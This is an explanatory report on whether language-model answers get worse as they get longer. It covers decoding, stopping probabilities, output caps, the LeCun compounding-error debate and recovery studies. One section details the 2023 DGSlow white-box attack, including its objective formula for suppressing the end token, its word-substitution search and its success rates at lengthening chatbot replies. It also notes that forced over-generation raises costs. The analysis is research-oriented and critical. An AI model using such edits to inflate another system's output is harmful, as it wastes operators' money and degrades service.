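# Do language models get worse as their answers get longer? Length attacks and long-form generation

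## How language models write, stop and run too long

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, and the same program can then answer questions, translate, summarise or hold a conversation. Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Their answers range from one word to the length of a book, and long answers can go wrong in ways that short ones rarely do. The text may wander from the request, contradict itself, or repeat one sentence until something cuts it off. This is usually called degradation with length.

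Researchers disagree about whether length itself makes answers worse. This matters in practice because anyone who writes to a model can push it toward a longer answer, on purpose or by accident. In this report, length pressure means anything in the input that has this effect. A 2023 attack on small chatbots used inputs that made replies longer, less relevant and more repetitive, but it remained unclear what the longer replies had revealed.

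### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short units of text. In Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A token can be a single letter or a whole word, and long words break into several tokens. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

The program first turns the user's request into a sequence of tokens. From that sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". A separate rule then picks one token. The program adds that token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating the cycle until the answer ends.

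Each token the model writes becomes part of its own input, treated much like the user's words. The basic generation procedure doesn't delete earlier choices or mark them as doubtful. If the model writes a wrong date in its second paragraph, it may build on that date in the ninth, although it may also correct it. The procedure also doesn't fix the answer's length in advance.

### Picking the next token

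The decoding method is the rule that picks a token from the list. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same request gives the same answer each time, apart from small numerical differences between computers. It never picks the second most probable token, even when the two probabilities are almost equal.

Temperature is a number that reshapes the probabilities before the program draws a token at random. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At any other temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Low temperatures come close to greedy decoding, and high ones make unlikely tokens more likely to be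 drawn.

Top-p sampling removes the unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the most likely token down until the total reaches a set threshold p, and draws only from the tokens it has counted. With the same three candidates and p set to 0.8, the total reaches 0.9 at the second token, so the program excludes the third. It then draws the first token with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

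Developers who use the leading commercial models have lost most of their control over temperature and top-p. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), developers must leave that model's temperature at 1.0 and can set top-p no lower than 0.99, which barely restricts sampling. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove both settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always uses reasoning. Google (2026) deprecated both settings in its Gemini API on 21 July 2026, so developers should stop relying on them. People who run downloaded models on their own machines can still choose any settings. Experiments with greedy decoding or low temperatures therefore bear more directly on downloadable and older models than on the newest commercial services.

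### How an answer ends

An answer can end in two ways. First, the model can produce an end token, a special token in its vocabulary that gets a probability at every step, just as ordinary words do. Developers put this token at the end of the example answers in the training data, so the model learns how probable an ending is at each point in a text. When the decoding method picks the end token, the program stops and returns the answer. Second, the answer can reach the output cap, the maximum number of tokens that every system sets for one answer. The system then cuts the text off, even in the middle of a sentence.

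Google's interface labels each answer STOP if it ended by itself and MAX_TOKENS if it hit the cap. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a user described repeatedly asking a Gemini 3 model for a very long document. The cap was 65,536 tokens, yet the answers ended at around 3,000 with the label STOP. This is a single user's test and the cause is unclear, but it shows that a high cap does not by itself produce long answers. An answer much shorter than requested is called an undershoot. Over-generation means producing an answer much longer than the task needs, often one that runs to the cap.

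The chance of stopping at each step determines how long answers run. Call it h, and suppose it is the same at every step. The probability that an answer ends at step n is (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ × h, because the model must continue for n − 1 steps and then stop. The mean length is then 1/h tokens, counting the end token, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. If h is 0.04, the mean is 25 tokens. If h falls by 1.5 percentage points to 0.025, the mean rises to 40 tokens, an increase of 60%.

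As the chance h of stopping at each token falls, the share of very long answers grows faster than the mean length. The probability that an answer runs past n tokens is (1 − h)ⁿ. Lowering h from 0.04 to 0.025 raises the probability of passing 100 tokens from about 1.7% to about 8%, nearly a fivefold increase.

An output cap hides part of the effect. If the system cuts every answer off at 50 tokens, the same fall in h raises the mean length only from about 22 tokens to about 29, because the cap truncates 13% of answers before the change and 28% after it. Researchers who test length pressure under a low cap will therefore underestimate how much the chance of stopping has changed.

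In real models h is far from constant. The end token is almost impossible in the middle of a sentence and quite likely after a closing remark. A slightly better model of the process has sentences of 20 tokens each and a probability q of stopping, which applies only at the end of a sentence. The mean length is then 20/q, which gives 40 tokens if q is one half and 100 tokens if q is one fifth. The answer can therefore more than double in length when the end token becomes less likely at a handful of places, even if the probabilities inside the sentences don't change.

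These figures assume random draws at a temperature of 1, and other settings can change them drastically. Greedy decoding stops only where the end token is the most probable token, so a steady probability of 0.04 would never end an answer. Lower temperatures also make stopping less likely. If one ordinary token held the remaining 0.96, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the chance of stopping from 0.04 to about 0.0017 and lengthen the mean answer from 25 steps to 577. Top-p sampling with p at 0.95 would exclude the end token entirely. This example is extreme, since many tokens usually share the remaining probability, but it shows why measurements of answer length are hard to interpret without the sampling settings.

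### How long answers can be now

Output caps now allow answers as long as books. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a cap of 128,000 tokens per answer, or very roughly 77,000 to 102,000 English words at Google's conversion rate. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the same cap for the model that followed in September. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newest model in the series, gives prices but no cap.

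OpenAI also allows GPT-6 Astra up to 128,000 tokens of output. The model's context window, the total it can handle at once, is 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Google allows even longer answers. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, writes up to 65,536 tokens in a single segment, and developers can use a feature called long decodes to continue past that point. Input and output share one limit of 1,048,576 tokens, so a long request leaves less room for the answer. Gemini 4 Argon, generally available since October, can also write up to 1,048,576 tokens this way. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, reported that the previous limit was 64,000 tokens. Kumari also gave a figure of 300,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, more than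 twice what Anthropic lists for the earlier Claude Opus 5, though that figure comes from a news report, not Anthropic's specifications.

The reader may see only part of a model's output. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps also use tokens. Google Cloud counts the model's thinking, its calls to other software and its final response against the same limit. If Gemini 4 Neon used 60,000 tokens for thinking within a single segment, about 5,500 would remain for the reply.

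Longer answers also cost more. Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a 500-token reply costs 2.5 cents and an answer that runs to the cap costs $6.40. An attacker who makes a model over-generate therefore does some financial damage even if the text is sound.

Developers still report problems with length in their current models, which can write too much or stop too early. Anthropic warns in its customer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that the model can elaborate beyond what a task needs, for example by surveying options it will not pursue, especially at higher effort settings. Anthropic says a short instruction to be brief is enough to correct this. It also describes rare cases, deep into long sessions, in which the model announces its next step and then ends its turn without taking it. OpenAI notes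 that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed and heavily formatted responses. Neither company says how often any of this happens. The excess text they describe is padding, a much milder fault than the irrelevant and repetitive replies of 2023.

### What it means for an answer to get worse

Researchers use "degradation with length" for several different outcomes, and a model can show one of them without the others.

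The mildest way answers can get worse with length is by containing more mistakes in total. A longer answer makes more statements, each of which could be wrong, so the number of mistakes can rise even if the error rate stays the same. For example, a 1,000-word answer with two mistakes and a 4,000-word answer with eight both average one mistake per 500 words. The total still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right, such as a programmer whose code fails because of one bad line.

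A rising error rate is a stronger finding than a rising number of errors, because it means that long answers contain more mistakes per thousand words or per item than short ones. The quality of the writing declines only when the rate rises. The choice of test can hide this difference. If a grader marks an answer wrong for any mistake, the score will fall with length even when the error rate is flat.

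The most dramatic outcome is a repetition loop, in which the model gets stuck writing the same span again and again. Error rates can miss these loops because the repeated sentence may be true. Loops are also easy to confuse with over-generation, because a model stuck in one never produces the end token and so runs to the length cap. But an answer can also reach the cap while saying something new in every paragraph. Automatic counts of repeated phrases also pick up harmless repetition, such as the chorus of a song or the fixed wording of a contract.

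The 2023 attack made replies longer, less relevant and more repetitive at once, so it is hard to tell which kind of degradation occurred. Pressure toward length may expose a general weakness in how language models write long texts, or only a flaw in the small chatbots tested.

One view is that long generation is inherently unstable, because each token becomes input for the next and a small departure from good text can lead to larger ones. Other researchers blame training, model size and decoding settings, all of which developers can change. The problem may also be that the model fails to stop. In that case, it writes well enough while it has something to write, and the text gets worse when it continues past that point without producing an end token.

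## The 2023 experiment on chatbots that raised the question

*White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented DGSlow, a method that edits a few words of a message so that a chatbot's reply becomes longer and less like the reply a person gave. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

Earlier attacks on text models had mostly used edits that made the output wrong. The group, at the University of California, Riverside, reported that edits forcing a longer output worked better against chatbots, and that the resulting replies were typically "irrelevant, lengthy, and repetitive". They suggested that length and accuracy are linked, and noted that large language models can generate very long outputs. Their own evidence came from three small models writing a sentence or two at a time.

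### Why one edited message does little

The experiment used recorded conversations between two people. In most of the datasets, each speaker has a persona, a short list of sentences describing them. The model plays speaker A and writes A's next reply based on A's persona, the conversation so far and B's latest message. The attacker plays speaker B and can't change earlier messages, so DGSlow edits only B's latest message.

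That leaves most of the input unchanged. If the latest message and six earlier ones have 15 words each, five changed words make up less than 5% of the conversation. Li and colleagues argued that the fixed history limits how much the reply changes, which would explain why attacks that targeted only accuracy did poorly.

They did not test this explanation, for instance by repeating the attack without the history, and older evidence counts against it. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) made ten kinds of unnatural change to conversations from four datasets, such as dropping messages, reordering them and shuffling their words. Common dialogue models were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. The history can't keep a model's replies stable if the model barely uses it. Small dialogue models may instead respond weakly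 to any modest change in their input, but Sankar and colleagues tested different models from those in the 2023 experiment, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Making the end token less likely

DGSlow combines an accuracy objective with a length objective. The accuracy objective uses the reference reply that comes with each test message. The model gives each token of that reply a probability, and DGSlow looks for edits that lower the sum of the log probabilities, which makes the model less likely to write the reference reply.

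The length objective works on the end token. A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the program then turns the logits into probabilities. At each position t in the reply, DGSlow takes the end token's logit and subtracts the average logit of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

L_eos = Σₜ (logitₜ(end) − Σₖ pₜ(k) × logitₜ(k))

Here k runs over the vocabulary. Edits that lower this sum make the end token less competitive, so the reply tends to be longer. DGSlow adds a penalty when the edited message differs too much in meaning from the original.

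A small drop in the end token's logit is enough to make replies much longer. T5, one of the three models, wrote replies averaging 15.2 tokens on one dataset, which corresponds to a constant 6.6% chance of stopping at each token. At a temperature of 1, lowering the end token's logit by 1 relative to all the others divides the odds of stopping by about 2.7, which cuts the chance to 2.5% and raises the mean length to about 40 tokens. Under attack, T5's replies on that dataset averaged 38.8 tokens.

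The two objectives can conflict, so DGSlow balances them. It computes a gradient for each, which measures how strongly each input word affects that objective, and then takes a weighted average of the two gradients. A solver picks the weights to try to reach a point where no small change improves one objective without harming the other.

DGSlow uses the combined gradient to find the words that matter most, then replaces them one at a time. It blanks out a word and uses BERT, a language model that fills in gaps, to generate 50 replacements. It discards antonyms, then any sentence that fails a grammar check or scores 0.7 or less for similarity to the original message, on a scale where 1 means the same. The chatbot answers each remaining version, and DGSlow ranks the versions by reply length divided by the summed probability of the reference tokens, so a longer reply or a less likely reference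 raises a version's rank.

Two versions go forward to the next round. There are five rounds, so DGSlow changes at most five words, and it may query the model at most 2,000 times. Li and colleagues call the search adaptive because a formula determines in each round whether to keep the best-ranked versions or random ones. With their settings, however, the search always keeps the best-ranked versions in the first three rounds and random ones in the last two.

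### How much longer the replies became

The researchers attacked DialoGPT-small (117 million parameters), which its developers trained on Reddit conversations, and two general text models, BART-base (139 million) and T5-small (60 million). Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers drew 100 test conversations at random from each of four public datasets, and each conversation had five to eight turns.

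An attack succeeded if the edited message stayed above the similarity threshold of 0.7 and the reply scored lower than before on overlap metrics, which count the words a reply shares with the reference. The table gives BLEU, one of these metrics, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Model | Mean reply length in tokens, before → after | BLEU, before → after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Skill Talk | DialoGPT | 16.1 → 25.5 | 14.5 → 9.1 | 71% |
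| | BART | 14.9 → 23.5 | 13.9 → 8.4 | 48% |
| | T5 | 14.1 → 28.7 | 14.1 → 9.1 | 57% |
| PersonaChat | DialoGPT | 15.2 → 25.7 | 18.4 → 15.7 | 70% |
| | BART | 13.7 → 31.9 | 18.1 → 9.3 | 97% |
| | T5 | 13.1 → 32.2 | 18.2 → 8.9 | 90% |
| ConvAI2 | DialoGPT | 12.4 → 28.5 | 12.8 → 11.7 | 64% |
| | BART | 10.6 → 23.8 | 12.2 → 6.5 | 57% |
| | T5 | 13.3 → 22.3 | 10.2 → 7.7 | 53% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | DialoGPT | 14.5 → 24.7 | 9.2 → 8.9 | 70% |
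| | BART | 14.7 → 34.3 | 8.0 → 4.2 | 98% |
| | T5 | 15.2 → 38.8 | 7.7 → 4.0 | 94% |

Replies grew by 57% to 155%. DGSlow had a higher success rate than five rival attacks in all twelve pairings of model and dataset. Four of the rivals aimed only to reduce accuracy and succeeded between 17% and 70% of the time. The fifth, NMTSloth, an earlier attack that lengthens machine translations, came closest to DGSlow in most pairings.

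An attack that aimed only to lengthen replies lowered BART's accuracy scores almost as often as one that also aimed at accuracy. The researchers ran a simplified DGSlow with only the length objective and without the reference reply. Its success rates on the four datasets were 46%, 88%, 51% and 90%, against 48%, 97%, 57% and 98% for the full method. A version that chose among candidate edits at random succeeded 30% to 61% of the time. The length-only result is the study's best evidence that longer replies are worse, as long as the scores measure quality.

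The edited messages also worked on models the attacker had not used to craft them. On EmpatheticDialogues, messages crafted against one model made the other two write replies 31% to 75% longer than usual, with success rates of 47% to 67%. DialoGPT differs in design from BART and T5, so the tendency to write longer replies is not limited to one design.

### What counted as a worse reply

Li and colleagues averaged three overlap metrics, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, and counted any fall in the average, however small, as a success. They used no human judges. If an edit produces a different reply that is exactly as good as the old one, its score will hardly ever be identical, and it will fall about half the time. A success rate near 50% can therefore occur without any loss of quality.

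One of the published success rates also doesn't fit the definition. NMTSloth succeeded in 95.69% of attacks on BART with PersonaChat, yet its edited messages had a mean similarity of 0.58 to the originals. If 95.69% of the messages had passed the 0.7 similarity threshold, the mean would be at least about 0.63, even if all the others had the lowest possible similarity of −1. Either the two figures cover different sets of messages, or the researchers computed one of them differently.

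Rates above 90% are too high for chance, but the metrics themselves could produce them, because all three tend to fall when a reply gets longer. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) designed *BLEU* to score machine translation. It is based on precision, the share of the candidate's words and short phrases that also appear in a reference. They added a penalty for short translations but none for long ones, because extra words already lower precision. Repetition lowers it too. In their example, the candidate is the word "the" seven times and the reference contains "the" twice, so the candidate's precision is 2/7. They also warned that scores for single sentences often differ from human judgement and that BLEU needs to match it only on average over a whole test set. DGSlow's success rate, however, depends on scores for single replies.

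ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It combines precision, the share of the reply that matches, and recall, the share of the reference that matches, into a score called F1, equal to 2PR/(P + R). If a reply of 15 tokens shares 6 of them, in order, with a reference of 10 tokens, its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.48. Adding 15 unrelated tokens at the end leaves recall at 0.6 but halves precision to 0.2, so F1 drops to 0.30 even though the first 15 tokens haven't changed.

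Added length lowers METEOR scores less. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, gave recall most of the weight, with the formula 10PR/(R + 9P), and added a separate penalty for scattered matches. Without that penalty, the score in the same example falls only from 0.57 to 0.50, and it rises to 0.58 if the 15 added tokens include one more word from the reference. This may be why BART's METEOR score on PersonaChat rose under attack, from 28.8 to 29.8, while its replies more than doubled in length and its BLEU score halved.

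Length can also move these scores in the other direction. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) includes a test on headlines in which each "summary" was just the opening words of the source text. With only the cut-off changing, the ROUGE F1 score peaked at about 18 words, 4.2 points higher than at the usual cut-off of 8.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether people rate longer chat replies lower, as the metrics do. Volunteers rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then split the replies by how much their length differed from the reference's, in either direction, with the cutoff at six words. Replies with the larger difference scored much lower on a version of BLEU that counts single words (0.10 against 0.17) and lower on METEOR (0.21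 against 0.24). The human ratings were 2.57 and 2.66, a difference well within chance. Across all the replies, ROUGE's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.1.

The overlap metrics look even less reliable on ConvAI2, one of the datasets in the DGSlow study. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers chat with ten versions of dialogue models and rate the conversations. The ratings were highly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.97 between two separate rounds. But they correlated negatively with the overlap metrics (−0.88 for BLEU, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR), so the models that people preferred tended to score worse. This makes a fall in BLEU poor evidence that a reply has got worse, though it doesn't show that the reply is better, because the study compared only ten systems and the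 scores and ratings came from different conversations.

### Where length and quality came apart

If DGSlow only added unrelated words to otherwise normal replies, a reply that doubled in length would keep about half its BLEU score, because precision would fall in proportion to length. By this calculation, BART's score on PersonaChat should have dropped from 18.1 to 7.7, but it dropped to 9.3. BLEU ended higher than predicted in ten of the twelve pairings of model and dataset. It matched the prediction for DialoGPT on Blended Skill Talk and was slightly lower for BART on the same dataset, at 8.4 against a predicted 8.8.

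The calculation is rough, partly because longer replies may also have avoided BLEU's brevity penalty. Still, they seem to have shared about as many words with the reference as the short ones did, or more, so the scores give little evidence that the models lost what they had been getting right.

Among DGSlow's own results, DialoGPT on EmpatheticDialogues is the clearest case of replies getting longer with little drop in scores. The model wrote 71% more, while BLEU fell only from 9.24 to 8.93. Scores fell even less when T5 received messages crafted against DialoGPT from the same dataset. Its replies were 57% longer than usual, while BLEU went from 7.73 to 7.70, ROUGE-L from 11.31 to 11.28 and METEOR from 10.34 to 10.33. The study still recorded a success rate of 47%, close to what harmless changes would produce.

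An attack could also count as successful when it shortened replies. UAT, a rival attack aimed at accuracy, cut DialoGPT's mean reply on PersonaChat from 15.2 tokens to 11.4. The average of the three metrics rose slightly, from 26.6 to 26.7, but UAT still had a 53% success rate. NMTSloth lengthened DialoGPT's replies on EmpatheticDialogues by 64% and raised the average score from 11.3 to 11.7, with a 65% success rate.

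The study contains no count of repeated phrases and no direct measure of relevance to the conversation. The evidence for "irrelevant" and "repetitive" is therefore the overlap scores and three sample exchanges with DialoGPT, all from one conversation, and the samples are a mixed lot:

- In a chat about food, the attacked reply is almost the same as the normal one, followed by an extra sentence about chatting on IRC, an old internet chat system that the model's persona mentions. The extra sentence is off topic, but the rest is no worse.
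- Another reply really does break down. It includes the sentence "My parents are over meaning feet" and the word "LOL" three times.
- After a message about cooking salmon, the normal reply is that the speaker is not a big fish fan, although the model's normal reply two turns earlier professed a love of fish. The attacked reply asks about side dishes and mentions asparagus in olive oil. It is longer than the normal reply and arguably better.

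The edited messages are another weakness of the comparison. Five new words can change much of a short chat message, and a similarity score of 0.7 allows a real change in meaning. The reference reply still answers the original message, so a model that responds sensibly to the edited one may lose points.

### Replies of a sentence or two

The experiment shows that, for short replies, someone with access to a small chatbot's internals can change a handful of words and make it write roughly one and a half to two and a half times as much. The extra text is sometimes off topic or garbled, but nobody rated the replies, so we don't know how often. Cutting each attacked reply back to its original length before scoring it, or asking people to compare the two versions, would have shown whether the attack made the opening worse or only made the reply too long.

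Very little of this applies to long documents. The highest mean length in the study, 38.8 tokens, is about 23 to 31 English words at Google's conversion rate. Current models with output limits of 128,000 tokens can write more than 3,000 times as much in one answer. A reply of 39 tokens is too short for an argument to drift over several pages, or for a mistake in one chapter to cause errors in the next.

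The study also gives only mean lengths. A mean of about 39 tokens could come from every reply having about that length, in which case the attack made the chatbots somewhat wordy. It could also come from 95% of replies staying at 15 tokens and 5% running to 500, in which case a few replies went badly wrong, perhaps in repetition loops. Those rare replies would be the most informative data on long generation, but the published averages can't show whether they exist.

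DGSlow lengthened replies by making the end token less likely, so much of the extra text probably came after the point where the model would normally have stopped, when it may have had nothing left to write. A request for a 2,000-word essay is different because the task gives the model enough to write about. The experiment had no condition that called for a longer reply, so it can't separate the effect of writing at length from the effect of writing past the model's usual stopping point.

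## The view that long generation is unstable by its nature

Researchers who consider long generation inherently unstable would say it hardly matters whether the 2023 attack made the chatbots write at length or write past their usual stopping point, because they think length itself makes answers worse. One reason for this view is that a model may be unable to undo its mistakes. Another is that repetition makes further repetition more likely.

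### The compounding-error argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling autoregressive language models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

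Suppose e is 0.1%, or one token in a thousand. The chance of a flawless answer falls to one half at about 700 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the output cap of several current models, it is below 1 in 10⁵⁵. To have an even chance of a flawless answer at that length, a model would need an error rate of at most one token in about 185,000. Halving e doubles the length a model can reach at the same odds, so a better model can write longer answers before it fails, but it still eventually fails.

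The formula gives the chance of at least one mistake, which can rise with length even when the error rate is constant. The argument that quality falls also depends on LeCun's assumption that an answer can't return to the tree of correct answers once it has left. Under that assumption, everything after the first mistake is part of a failed answer, and the amount of such text grows with length.

| Answer length in tokens (e = 0.1%) | Chance of a flawless answer | Average share of the text from the first mistake on |
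|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 80% |

The replies in the 2023 experiment were too short for this effect to matter much at such a low e. Lengthening a reply from 15 tokens to 39, as the attack did with T5, would raise the chance of a mistake only from 1.5% to 3.8%. With an e of 5%, it would rise from 54% to 86%. Compounding can therefore explain the worse replies only if the small chatbots made mistakes very often.

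Mistakes could have lasting effects because of exposure bias. During training, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, so once its own answer contains a mistake, its input no longer resembles the training data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds a formal theory on this mechanism. The theory assumes that adding tokens never brings an answer closer to the reference answer. This rules out correcting an earlier error, but whether models can do that is the main question critics raise.

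A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* made a similar case without defining a mistake. If a model's probabilities differ from those of human writing by a fixed average amount per token, the differences add up. At 0.01 bits per token, a 1,000-token text from the model would typically be about 1,000 times more probable under the model than under the human distribution. But a text can be correct even if people would be very unlikely to write it, so this argument shows drift in style more than loss of quality.

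### Harmless errors and recovery

Critics accept LeCun's algebra but dispute its assumptions. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), the argument assumes that every token has the same chance of error, that errors are independent, and that the model cannot recover from them. (An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it.) LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

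Many errors do no harm. If a model writes "big" where "large" would have been better, nothing later depends on it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, drew on earlier studies to argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. These key tokens include factual claims and logical connectives. The others become easier to predict as the text accumulates. Their formula for a correct answer is

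P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and the two values of e are the error rates for key and other tokens. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, the model gets 1% of them wrong, and it makes almost no other mistakes. A 1,000-token answer is then correct about 40% of the time. If the model got 1% of all tokens wrong, the figure would be about 1 in 23,000.

This answers LeCun only if k grows more slowly than the answer's length. If key tokens stay at 9% of the answer, the decay is still exponential, and a 4,000-token answer has 360 key tokens and a 3% chance of being correct. If k only doubled to 180, the chance would be 16%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect k to grow slowly or level off, because even a book-length argument involves only a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one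 benchmark. They also describe how a wrong key token can lead the rest of the answer to agree with the mistake, which is the kind of lasting damage LeCun's argument depends on.

Allowing for recovery would change the prediction more. Suppose an answer has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 1% chance of returning at each token. The share of text that is off track rises but levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however long the answer gets. Miranda proposed testing whether a model of this kind fits real results better than LeCun's formula, especially for systems where a separate program checks each step.

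Models do sometimes recover from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that when researchers planted errors in models' reasoning, the models could detect and correct them unprompted, but often missed simple ones. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than the models' own.

More recent evidence comes from agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in many steps. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (55%) and 66 of 201 in web tasks (33%). *SecondChance* (2026) measured complete recovery, which is harder than correcting the original error. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with a plan. Across all the models, only 72 of 1,437 runs with a plan recovered completely. Some of the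 benchmark's errors have no known fix, so a perfect score may be impossible.

*SecondChance* also supports the claim that errors can be harmless. In one of its test environments, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place. But agents get a response from software after each action, and a model writing an essay does not, so these recovery rates may be too high for long prose.

### Testing the formula

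If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the share of flawless answers would fall exponentially with the number of steps. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, using GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. The models had to move every letter of a string one place along an alphabet, add long integers, or multiply strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. Each problem had one correct answer. The researchers made the problems longer and counted only completely correct answers, usually out of 100 at each length.

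The exponential curve failed on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short problems and then fell faster than the curve allows. The length at which half the answers were correct ranged from 7 items to 344. Hou and colleagues described the fall with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

where N is the number of items, β₀ is the error rate for a single item, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra item. An α of 1 gives LeCun's curve, and the fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. With β₀ at 0.001 and α at 1.03, accuracy at 100 items is about 15%, compared with 90% if α were 1. Other curves with two parameters fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the faster fall is clear.

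Errors are therefore not independent, and their dependence makes long answers worse than LeCun's formula predicts. The result differs from what Arbuzov and colleagues expect partly because no error is harmless in these tasks, where even one wrong digit makes a sum wrong.

The faster fall is poor evidence that mistakes already written cause more mistakes. A flawless answer contains no earlier mistakes, so its probability depends only on the chance of making a first one, and that chance must have risen as the problems grew. The input grew along with the output, and each request contained ten problems, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of answer length. When Gemini 2.5 Pro split the Pauli problems into two parts and combined the results, the length at which it got half of them right rose from about 80 items to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155.

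Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, proposed that such failures happen when small errors in attention add up until they cross a threshold and change the output. Attention is the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Their formula, which also has two parameters, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a range of repetitive tasks, with some deviations.

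A long task can be completed through many short answers. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) asked for one step at a time and took votes on each. The error rate per step rose sharply when a response ran past about 700 tokens. This fits the view that length causes errors, but responses may instead run longer because they have already gone wrong.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, came closest to separating the effect of earlier mistakes from that of length. In one of their tasks, a model writes the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and so on. The researchers took a model's partial answer, changed some correct letters to wrong ones or wrong letters to correct ones, and had the model write the next letter again.

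Earlier mistakes lowered the chance that the next letter was right, even though the correct letter depends only on the input. Mistakes across the whole answer mattered about twice as much as mistakes among the last ten letters, and adding mistakes lowered accuracy more than fixing them raised it. This is strong evidence that errors can cause more errors.

Length had a limited effect of its own. Among answers with the same share of earlier mistakes, longer ones did worse, but 95% of the drop came within the first 67 letters. The researchers estimated this effect statistically and did not vary length directly. An error rate that rises early and then levels off fits their results better than one that keeps rising.

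Amit and colleagues also analysed more than 50 models without changing the answers. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers graded each item by its position. If a model skips one letter, nearly every later letter can count as wrong even if the model makes no other mistakes.

### How repetition feeds on itself

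The evidence for self-reinforcement is more direct when the fault is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that decoding methods that search for the most probable text often produce bland, incoherent or looping output. One such method is beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once. This was surprising because the models did well on many other language tasks. The researchers proposed top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, as a remedy. Because it changes only the decoding method, its success suggests that long text need not degenerate.

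Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition builds up. GPT-2 and BART often got stuck repeating a sentence under greedy decoding, although such repetition is very rare in human writing (0.02% in one collection of Wikipedia articles). When the researchers repeated a sentence in the input, the probability that the model would write it again rose with the number of copies. The effect was usually stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which greedy decoding favours.

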